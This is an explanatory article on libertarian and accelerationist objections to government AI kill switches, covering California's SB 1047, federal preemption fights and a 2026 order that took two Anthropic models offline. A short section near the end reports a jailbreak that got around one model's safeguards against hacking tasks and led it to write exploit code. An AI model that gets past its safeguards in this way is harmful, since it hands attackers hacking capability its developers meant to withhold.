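# Accelerationist and libertarian objections to government kill switches for AI

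## What an AI kill switch is, and the case against giving it to government

An AI kill switch is a way to stop an AI system, or the computers that run it, when someone judges the system has become dangerous. The term comes from heavy machinery, where one lever can halt a whole factory floor. American lawmakers have tried to write the idea into law more than once. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a shutdown clause, in 2024, and two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. A month earlier, a Commerce Department order led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide. They were offline for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

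Technology investors, libertarian writers and some policy analysts oppose such powers. They mainly object to government control of the switch, though some also object to laws that require developers to build one.

### Four things under one name

Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches without having settled who would use them, what they would turn off, or when. Part of the trouble is that "kill switch" covers at least four different things.

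A developer's shutdown capability is a company's ability to stop its own model. The company decides whether to stop the service it runs on servers it controls, for one customer or for all of them. This is not technically hard. "You literally unplug a cable," the RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep this ability in working order. The capability has a large gap, because it cannot stop copies of a model on other people's machines. Some developers publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, and anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy.

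A government shutdown order is a legal command from an official, which the company carries out with whatever technical means it has. What stops depends on the order's wording and on what the company can do. The Commerce Department's June letter barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, but the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so the practical effect was what *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls a global kill switch.

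Engineers could also build a remote trigger into the hardware. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described one version to Hall in which each data-center chip must receive a message from "the authorities" every minute or stop working. Whoever sends the message would control whether the chip runs. Withholding it would stop everything on the chip, including published models, private models, and unrelated work. Nitzberg raised this as a possibility, whereas a developer's off switch already exists wherever a company runs its own servers.

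The last option is to cut the electricity. The data center's operator, the utility, or an official who can command either of them can decide to do this, and every customer in the building loses power. Vermeer thinks local cuts might have been enough for the incidents seen so far, provided the defenders know where the system is running, but that cutting power worldwide would be "almost impossible".

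The objections apply to these four with different force. A company's ability to stop its own product gives officials no new power by itself. A shutdown order does, but the company has to carry it out and can argue, stall or sue. A trigger in the chip bypasses the company, so an objector who fears the state should fear it most. Critics' own use of the term adds to the confusion. The Cato Institute's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026) applies it in the title to a licensing plan, under which government would approve models before release. Refusing permission to launch a model and stopping one that millions of people already use both give officials leverage over a company, but they need different laws and cause different harms.

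### Who objects

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. It manages funds that own parts of technology companies, including AI developers, so a law that makes models more expensive or riskier to release could lower the value of those holdings. The firm's philosophy appears in Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long credo praising markets and growth that ends with a list of "patron saints".

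The first name on that list is @BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon. Verdon is the best-known advocate of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that favors fast, decentralized technological development and opposes central control of AI. Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) describes him as a former quantum computing engineer at Google who went on to co-found Extropic, a start-up with about $14 million in seed funding to develop a new kind of AI chip. Verdon therefore also has a commercial interest, because a mandatory trigger in AI chips would apply to the kind of product Extropic wants to sell.

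The Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, both think tanks in Washington, and Reason magazine are motivated more by a belief in limited government than by enthusiasm for rapid AI development. Many of their arguments about AI grew out of older fights over the internet. When the free-speech organization FIRE brought together Adam Thierer of R Street and Jennifer Huddleston of Cato, their discussion began with whether the Federal Communications Commission was trying to bully social media companies. Reason's writers have since addressed shutdown powers directly. Ibrahim (2026) argues in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI* that the House bill would harm both competition and the country's security.

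Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy and is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is often on the same side as the accelerationists but is not an e/acc adherent. In an interview with the podcaster Wiblin, he called AI-assisted bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously", said some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years, and worried about the power AI companies would hold if they grew to be worth $50 trillion. His caution about regulation comes from his view that democratic government is meant to react to what the public wants, not run ahead of it.

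These people disagree about a good deal. Andreessen counts "existential risk" among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" against technology and holds that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, while Ball takes the catastrophic risks seriously. Verdon and Ball both distrust concentrated corporate power, while Cato's writers mostly criticize the executive branch. They also differ on remedies. Ball and Kevin Frazier have proposed that developers voluntarily submit models for government testing, a plan they discussed for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Cato's Juan Londoño wants Congress to pass a statute with firm limits. Andreessen's manifesto contains no procedure for handling a dangerous model.

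### The censorship argument

Laid out in steps, the argument about speech looks like this:

1. People use AI models to write, to look things up and to form opinions, so what a model produces is a form of expression.
2. A company loses customers and revenue for as long as its model is off. If an official can turn the model off, the company has a strong reason to keep that official happy.
3. Officials have opinions about what models ought to produce, and some of them will act on those opinions.
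4. Therefore a power to shut models down gives officials influence over what the models produce, even if they never use it and even if the law that grants it never mentions speech.

Cato has argued for the opening premise for years. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2024) presents generative AI as a tool for making art and arguments, and regulation as a threat to it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), written for TechFreedom, another think tank, makes the constitutional case. It argues that the First Amendment protects AI output because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies have a right to editorial control, which they exercise when they choose training data and set a model's guardrails.

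Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. FIRE has filed a brief in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, urging the court to treat the output as protected, because judges might decide otherwise. Even if courts fully accepted Barthold's argument, it would not invalidate every shutdown law. American courts are generally more lenient with laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, and that leniency could probably extend to a law aimed at systems that escape their operators' control. The argument therefore rests mainly on the worry that an official would use safety as a pretext for a politically motivated shutdown.

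There is some evidence that officials behave this way. Mchangama, who writes on free speech, recounts a Senate hearing at which a Google executive conceded that language models sometimes invent facts. Google's model Gemma had fabricated defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn, who replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day. The episode supports the premise about leverage, but it also weakens the case for treating a statutory switch as the decisive danger, because Blackburn had no legal power to order a shutdown. Officials can already pressure AI companies, and nobody has measured how much more effective a formal shutdown power would make that pressure.

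Other writers make the same point about related powers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against government vetting of models before release. It warns that an administration able to veto a release could begin by demanding safeguards against cyberweapons, and that later administrations could move on to demands about what the model may say. In a Cato Institute post about a Colorado law on AI, Inserra observed that if one state may punish output it dislikes, states with the opposite politics may do the same. Even Platformer, a technology newsletter with little sympathy for hands-off AI policy, acknowledges in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* that an administration might use licensing to block models it considers "woke", and that some worry is warranted.

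Cato's most general statement came in October 2026, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* Londoño (2026) writes there that policymakers have hurried to put guardrails on AI companies, while the government's own power to punish those companies has few clear limits, and that this leaves protected expression at risk. The argument covers every sanction available to government, of which a shutdown order is only the most drastic. An earlier piece, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), says AI deserves special concern because retaliation is a particular risk when the product can create expressive content. Stopping such a product can give an official some control over public debate, which stopping a company's tractors would not.

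### The abuse argument

The other argument does not depend on speech, and would apply to a model that did nothing but design bridges.

1. A legal power to shut down AI systems remains in force after the people who wrote it have left office.
2. Those people cannot choose who will hold the power next.
3. A central switch lets one office do alone what would otherwise take the agreement of many separate companies and users.
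4. Therefore lawmakers should judge the power by what its worst plausible holder would do with it, and not by the intentions of its designers.

People often cite Andreessen's manifesto here, though it never discusses shutdown powers. It attacks statism, central planning, "speech control and thought control" and unaccountable experts in general. Its main argument against central control, borrowed from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that useful knowledge is scattered among the people closest to each transaction, so even an honest central planner cannot know enough to plan well. This argument applies only partly to kill switches, because turning off one malfunctioning system takes far less knowledge than setting prices for an economy. It still takes some, and Nitzberg made the same point to Hall when he said that the people operating the switch may have to decide before they have all the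 information.

Verdon's case for decentralization is closer to the abuse argument. The aim, according to Reason, is for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to arrive quickly and stay beyond the control of any single corporation or government. The question in the interview's title is whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", after the constitutional right to keep and bear arms. By that analogy, citizens with capable AI of their own are a check on a state that also has it. This too is a view about who should control AI in general, and a shutdown power is one instance of what it opposes.

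If control over AI is dispersed, no office can abuse a kill switch, but none can use one to stop a system that is doing serious harm either. E/acc's critics and admirers weigh this tradeoff differently. Verdon's position will appeal to people who think such a system is unlikely, while Ball has more reason to hesitate because he thinks some of the dangers are real.

Londoño's July piece applies the abuse argument to an actual shutdown. Londoño wrote that after the June order, an administration needed only some legal tool, such as export controls, to retaliate against an AI company whenever it wished. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some respects than a formal one, which would at least publish its reasons and allow appeals. Londoño concludes that Congress should define and limit the power. This position is very different from Verdon's, and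 it shows that a person can accept every premise of the abuse argument and still want a statute.

### Replies

Defenders of public authority point out that private companies already hold a kill switch. When Google withdrew Gemma, nobody voted on the decision and no user could appeal it. Companies also have little incentive to use the switch when they should, because a shutdown loses a company business and helps its rivals. As Vermeer told Hall, "the incentives are just not aligned" even where the switch is trivial to build. Libertarians reply that a company withdrawing its own model is making an editorial choice, on Barthold's theory, and that its customers can go to a competitor, an option they don't have with a government. Libertarians have less to say about the incentive problem, since the people a runaway system harms may never have been the company's customers and so couldn't punish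 it by leaving.

Another reply accepts that officials will be tempted to misuse a kill switch and tries to limit when they can use it. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a listed incident had occurred, such as unintended conduct by an AI system that killed at least ten people, and the company could challenge the order in a federal appeals court. No listed incident concerns a viewpoint or topic, so an official who wanted to punish a model for its politics would have to invent an incident and defend the claim in court. Anthropic favors a similar approach. When it protested the June order, it said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). A Cato Institute commentary quoted the statement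 and endorsed its standards of transparency, fairness and evidence.

How much court review protects a company depends on its timing and on the wording of the trigger. A court that rules weeks after a shutdown cannot restore the time the company lost, and the official who wants the order also makes the first finding that an incident took place. Threats are a harder problem, because if a company changes its model to avoid an order, there is no order for a court to review. A narrow trigger still helps, because a threat carries less weight when both sides know that the official could not lawfully carry it out.

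Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, responds to libertarians using their own principles. Libertarians have never thought that liberty includes a right to hit people. Soares argues that it also doesn't give a factory owner the right to fill a neighbor's air with lead dust, unless the owner can pay for the damage. He applies the same rule to imposing a risk of damage, arguing that someone who takes a gamble, keeps the winnings and leaves others with losses too large to repay is in effect stealing from them.

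Ordinary liability insurance deals with most such gambles, but it fails where the loss is everyone's death, since nobody would be left to collect. Soares proposes that a developer who endangers everyone should have to pay everyone in advance, in proportion to the risk, before being allowed to take it, and that developers who cannot pay should stop. Soares does not expect any country to set up such a scheme, and turns to governments as a last resort, with little confidence that they will do the job well.

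An accelerationist can reject the conclusion by denying that the risk is nearly that large, as Andreessen would. Rejecting it on principle is harder, because most libertarians already believe that people are responsible for the harm they impose on others. But the abuse argument is about who should have the power to stop a developer, so a libertarian could agree with Soares that someone may do it and still not trust the Department of Homeland Security with that power.

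## 2024: the shutdown clause in California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. Legislators amended it ten times before it reached the governor, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Some of those amendments changed what a developer would have to be able to shut down, so whether an objection to the clause was right depends a good deal on when it was made.

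### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed in August, applied to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 operations, so the bill dealt mostly with models that nobody had built yet.

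The bill required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a covered model. A developer had to be able to stop the training run, the model, and any copies or modified versions under its control. It also had to write a safety protocol setting its own conditions for a shutdown, publish a redacted copy, and follow the protocol. When carrying out a shutdown, it had to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

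The bill placed a separate duty on operators of large computing clusters, which it defined as networked machines with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that minimum capacity would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down any resources that customer was using to train or run models. A June draft had mentioned only training.

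The state attorney general would enforce the bill by suing. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a developer could owe up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. Cluster operators would face far smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation.

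No version of SB 1047 let a state official shut down a model without a court order. As introduced, the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), let a judge hearing a suit by the attorney general order a full shutdown or the deletion of the model and its weights. Deletion required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The next paragraph of the bill authorized a shutdown without that condition, but by April an analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described the condition as applying to both. The law firm Orrick (2024) read the July version as allowing officials to seek the modification, shutdown or deletion of models in special cases.

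The final text dropped shutdown from the list of remedies, but this may not have changed much. A court could still grant "injunctive or declaratory relief" and anything else it considered appropriate, which is broad enough to include an order to switch a model off. The harm condition now applied to the largest penalties and no longer to injunctions. An attorney general with a political grudge would still have needed to prove a violation and persuade a judge, and so would have had much less power than an official who could shut down a model directly.

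The clause in the February text closest to a government kill switch dealt with emergencies. It would have required a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could then order. The clause gave the governor no new powers, but the guidance would have covered how existing ones might apply to AI.

### Why a shutdown duty can amount to a ban on open weights

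The best-known objection to the clause came from people who publish or use open-weight models. It runs as follows:

1. A developer cannot stop copies of a published model on other people's machines. Building an off switch into the release would not help, because anyone who holds the weights can modify them and take the switch out.
2. A developer that has published its weights therefore cannot obey a law that requires it to be able to stop every copy.
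3. The only way to obey such a law is not to publish.
4. So the law bans the open release of every model it covers, even if it never mentions open release.

The reasoning is sound whether open models are good or dangerous, but it assumes that the law reaches every copy. By early April, the California Chamber of Commerce was making a version of this argument to legislators, complaining that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might also be liable for uses they could not control (CalChamber, 2024).

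Much depended on the wording. For example, suppose a developer spends $150 million and 2 × 10^26 operations training a model, then publishes the weights. A startup downloads them, spends $200,000 fine-tuning the model to read insurance claims, and runs the result on its own servers.

Under the February text, a full shutdown meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The startup's version was a derivative model, since the bill counted modified copies. It's less clear who the "person" was. If the word meant anybody, the developer had to be able to shut down the model on the startup's servers. It couldn't do that, so it could not lawfully have published the model. If the word meant only the party that owed the duty, the developer just had to be able to shut down the model on its own computers.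 The first reading fits the words better, because the bill defined "person" to include any individual, company or other private group, and a cautious lawyer would have told the developer to assume that reading.

The February bill offered one exemption from the shutdown duty, for developers who could make a "positive safety determination" about their model. This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. The determination had to account for later modifications, which is very hard to do for a model that anyone is free to retrain.

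### How the clause narrowed

By June 5 the bill referred to computers held by the original developer or by a cluster operator. It also excluded models obtained under a license that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated, apparently meaning open-source licenses, which anyone can accept without asking permission. CalChamber found the wording unnecessarily hard to interpret and said the exclusion was inadequate anyway.

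The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) largely agreed that the shutdown requirement was a problem, and acknowledged that it had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". Its staff rewrote the definition of a shutdown so that developers could build the capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model rather than the model itself, and excluded derivatives that the developer did not control. The committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain an unalterable kill switch. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing (transcript published by CalMatters). He had already promised to change the requirement to meet open-source concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

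This reassurance claimed slightly more than the text supported. The new definition had three parts: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Only the last part mentioned control. In his July 1 letter to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener nevertheless wrote that the shutdown provision applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in a letter of August 2 that this was "not accurate" and that the requirement applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it.

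The firm's objection to the wording had some merit, but less than its letter suggested. The bill also defined "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy, so a copy that someone downloaded would have counted as a derivative, and the developer would not have had to be able to shut it down. However, a court could still have held that an exact copy was a covered model as well, and a company deciding whether to publish weights worth $100 million would not want to depend on a judge choosing the more favorable definition.

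Legislators closed the gap within three weeks, amending the bill on August 19 and August 22. The final definition refers to "a covered model controlled by a developer". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise described the duty as an ability to turn off models that companies directly control.

Under this final text, the developer in the example can publish its weights without breaking the shutdown clause, because it only has to be able to halt its training run and the copies it runs itself. The startup controls its own version and can keep running it if the developer shuts down. The startup doesn't have to build its own switch either, because $200,000 of fine-tuning is far below the level at which the bill would treat it as a developer.

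### The wider campaign against the bill

Shutdown was a side issue for several of the bill's most prominent opponents. Dean Ball attacked SB 1047 the week it was introduced, in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He predicted that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", but he mentioned the shutdown duty only as one item in a quoted list of requirements. He objected mainly to the safety determination that developers would have to make before training began.

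Ball objected to it on practical grounds. He wrote that a model's general performance is fairly predictable before training but its specific abilities are not, and that harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. As an example, he had GPT-4 write an email asking the staff of a wastewater plant to reset their passwords. The model couldn't determine whether the request came from the plant's IT director or a hacker. Ball compared the rule to making Apple guarantee that a MacBook it hadn't built yet would never help anyone commit a serious crime. He also thought the bill made open models impossible, because clauses separate from the shutdown clause required developers to prevent other people from causing critical harm with a model or its derivatives.

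He overstated the criminal liability when he wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony because the certification was under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, as a16z more or less concedes in its own letter, so an honest mistake would not have qualified.

The Assembly committee agreed with part of this criticism. By June the safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption", and CalChamber had pointed out that developers needed to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had decided whether it was exempt. The committee removed the exemption, which had also been the way to avoid the shutdown duty. Opponents of kill switches were left with a bill that required one from every developer of a covered model.

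Ball later warned that regulators tend to widen their remit. SB 1047 gave some grounds for this worry, because from 2027 a state agency would have set the compute thresholds that decided which models were covered. However, only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum training cost. The committee considered the agency's discretion tightly limited, but a16z called it "unchecked" and argued that the minimum meant little because even young AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Both views can be partly right, because the minimum would have protected cheap models permanently, but as spending rose the law would have applied to more companies without being amended.

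The venture firm, which reported investments in nearly 100 AI development companies, was late to raise the kill switch as an issue. In June its general partner Anjney Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, argued at length that the bill would crush open-source research and drive startups away, but he did not mention shutdown. He objected to holding developers liable when someone else misuses or modifies their models, and wanted "zero liability at the model layer". The firm published an open letter about a week before Wiener's, saying that the bill would "stifle open-source AI" (Fortune, 2024).

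The August letter gave the kill switch its own section, which made two arguments besides the dispute about control. One was that every model would need a switch, because developers can't know before training whether a model will be covered. That was a fair complaint about the February bill, which also covered models that performed as well as the largest ones. It was weak by August, because the test had become one of compute and cost, and a company about to spend $100 million on computing normally knows that before training starts.

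The firm also argued in its letter that a kill switch is a security risk because hackers can use it "as easily as regulators", and it compared the requirement to backdoors in encryption. The comparison works for a switch hidden inside a model that thousands of people run, since one stolen key could disable every copy. SB 1047 did not require such a switch after June. A developer could comply by being able to stop its own servers, which it can already do, and an intruder with enough access to turn off those servers was already a threat before the bill. Some of the concern remains, because requiring a prompt shutdown might lead a company to let a single control shut down more of its systems.

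The letter does not mention the cluster operator's switch, the one that would have let a company stop somebody else's model. An open-weight developer or startup that rented enough compute would have depended on an operator legally required to be able to cut it off. Cloud companies can generally do this anyway, and the bill did not require them to use that ability at any particular time. Still, people who worry about central points of control had more reason to examine this clause than the one they attacked.

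Brian Chau of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future wrote in his newsletter, From the New World, that SB 1047 would "intentionally destroy the startup and open source AI ecosystems". The record of amendments doesn't support the claim of intent. Wiener repeatedly changed the bill in response to complaints from open-source developers, and from the beginning the bill included a plan for a public computing cluster that startups could use.

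### Which objections survived

The open-weight argument was right about a defect in an earlier version of the bill, but the legislature fixed it, and the argument mostly fails against the final text. The bill did not define "controlled", which leaves two cases in doubt. A developer might publish weights under a license that it can revoke, which would give it some legal control over copies it has no technical means of stopping. It might also host a customer's fine-tuned version on its own servers, where both companies could be said to control it. The shutdown duty seems likely to cover the hosted version. It probably doesn't cover the licensed copies, because a duty to have a "capability" makes little sense where no capability is possible.

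Open-weight developers still had a complaint about liability. The final bill prohibited releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it required reasonable care to prevent such harm. If the startup in the example had removed the model's safeguards and a terrorist had then used its version, a court could have asked whether the developer should have foreseen it. Midha and CalChamber objected to this liability, which the narrower shutdown clause did not remove.

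Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, raised a different problem in August 2024, arguing that developers would be reluctant to build on models that could be switched off. Under the bill's final amendments, this objection did not apply to businesses that download a model's weights, because the original developer did not have to be able to shut down their copies, and in practice couldn't.

They don't answer her when a business rents access to a model on the developer's servers. If the startup in the example had built its insurance product that way, a full shutdown would have ended its service at once. The final bill required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but not the losses of ordinary customers, and the shutdown clause did not require notice to them. Andreessen Horowitz made the same point in its August letter, warning that startups "may suddenly lose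 access" if the attorney general ordered a shutdown. A court would have had to issue the order, but the startup would still have gone offline.

It is hard to judge how much SB 1047 would have added to this risk. A business that rents a model already depends on a company that can withdraw it, change it or go bankrupt. The bill would have added the developer's published shutdown conditions and the possibility of a court order. Publishing the conditions might have helped customers, who could have read them in advance. But a developer that feared a lawsuit for acting too slowly might have shut a model down too early, and its customers would have borne much of the losses. Some of them would presumably have switched to open-weight models, the opposite of what Li feared for the open-source community.

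### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His veto message never mentions shutdown, kill switches or open-source models. Its closest reference is to "certain safeguards and policies", in the opening summary.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even basic functions performed by large models.

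Newsom's reasons only partly matched the opponents' arguments. He shared their concern about curtailing innovation. But a16z had complained that the thresholds would cover too many startups, whereas Newsom worried about the small models they left out, so a bill written to satisfy him might have covered more companies. Midha had called the catastrophic risks "entirely non-existent concerns", but Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with anyone who said there was no problem to solve.

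## 2025 to June 2026: federal preemption and the Anthropic shutdown order

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, other states kept writing AI laws, and technology companies asked Congress to override them with federal law, which is called preemption. A broad enough preemption law would keep any state from passing another bill like SB 1047, which included a shutdown clause. It would not limit the federal government's own powers, which a federal official used in June 2026 to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

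### Congress and the state laws

Republicans in Congress first proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a 2025 budget bill and then shortened it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. A coalition of tech companies then hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, with support from David Sacks, the White House's AI chief at the time. That failed in December, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The newsletter Transformer, in *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, attributed both defeats to the sponsors' attempt to remove state rules without offering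 a meaningful federal standard in exchange.

In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order can't repeal a state law, so the administration can only use it to sue a state or withhold money from it for keeping the law.

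By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. Her party will have more influence from January, when it takes control of both chambers, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

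Kill switches figured very little in the preemption debate. Advocates of preemption complained mainly about differing state rules. Shutdown is not among the FRONTIER Act's three areas of preemption, so a state could apparently still require developers to be able to stop their models. But a duty to publish the conditions for a shutdown, which SB 1047 also contained, might count as risk transparency and be preempted.

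Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in 2025, requires government restrictions on the lawful private use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Although the act was written to protect computing from the state, it also places duties on companies that let AI run critical infrastructure. A Montanan could invoke it against a state official who tried to shut down a data center, but not against a federal order, because valid federal law prevails over state law.

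### Ball's learning period and the "veto point"

Dean Ball, an early critic of SB 1047, drafted his own bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It would have created a three-year "learning period" during which states could not impose new obligations on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. In the bill's findings, Ball argues that a patchwork of state rules especially burdens startups and open-source communities, and that tort law suits a fast-changing technology better than licensing does.

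Shutdown is not one of the four areas, so during the learning period a state could have adopted SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to stop a model, though probably not its requirement to publish a safety protocol, which is a disclosure mandate. At the federal level, Ball's draft would have required developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish a safety framework. In it, they would give their criteria for halting training or deployment and state "whether and how" they could promptly shut down hosted copies of a model. A developer without that ability could apparently comply by admitting it. Because the draft refers to hosted copies under the developer's control, it avoids the defect that made the first version of SB 1047 a threat to open weights.

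In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which was much closer to what Ball feared. It would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers who deployed without complying would owe $1 million a day. The department would also have to recommend ways to manage or prevent artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Reason magazine's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory Regime* quotes Ball calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", and adds the economic objection that compliance would take time and money away from keeping America's lead in AI.

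The two positions are consistent, because Ball wanted neither fifty state rulebooks nor a federal gatekeeper. But existing federal powers can serve as a veto even if no new one is created, and Ball's draft expressly left other federal law untouched. Preemption therefore helps a company that worries about inconsistent state requirements, but it doesn't help someone who worries that one office could switch off AI everywhere, since the federal government might have that reach and no state does.

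### The June 12 letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking tasks. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak" that bypassed some of the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

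At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties without explaining why the restriction was necessary, according to the Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

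The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the letter took effect immediately, leaving no time to build a nationality check, so the company turned both models off for everyone that night. Its other models kept running. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that these included some of the researchers who might have been needed to fix the problem.

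Anthropic's staff removed access through the company's ordinary control of its own service, under legal threat from the government. Nobody at the Commerce Department operated a technical switch, so the case offers no evidence about the dangers of a trigger built into chips. It shows that officials may not need such a trigger when a company keeps its model on servers it controls and is unwilling to risk prosecution.

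Transformer argued in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that officials meant to shut the models down for Americans too, and that they chose export controls knowing the only way to comply was to withdraw the models completely. It relied partly on an Axios report in which an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. If that official spoke for the administration, the government used the rule about foreigners as a legal means of shutting the models down for everyone.

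### Two accounts of the flaw

Sacks, who had recently left the White House, gave the fullest public defense of the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's guardrails could fail, which would expose the hacking abilities of Mythos to people who shouldn't have them. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote in a post reproduced in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), a collection of reactions. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation.

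In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic described something much smaller, a technique that "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen Fable identify this way were minor and already known. After two weeks of review, the company added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

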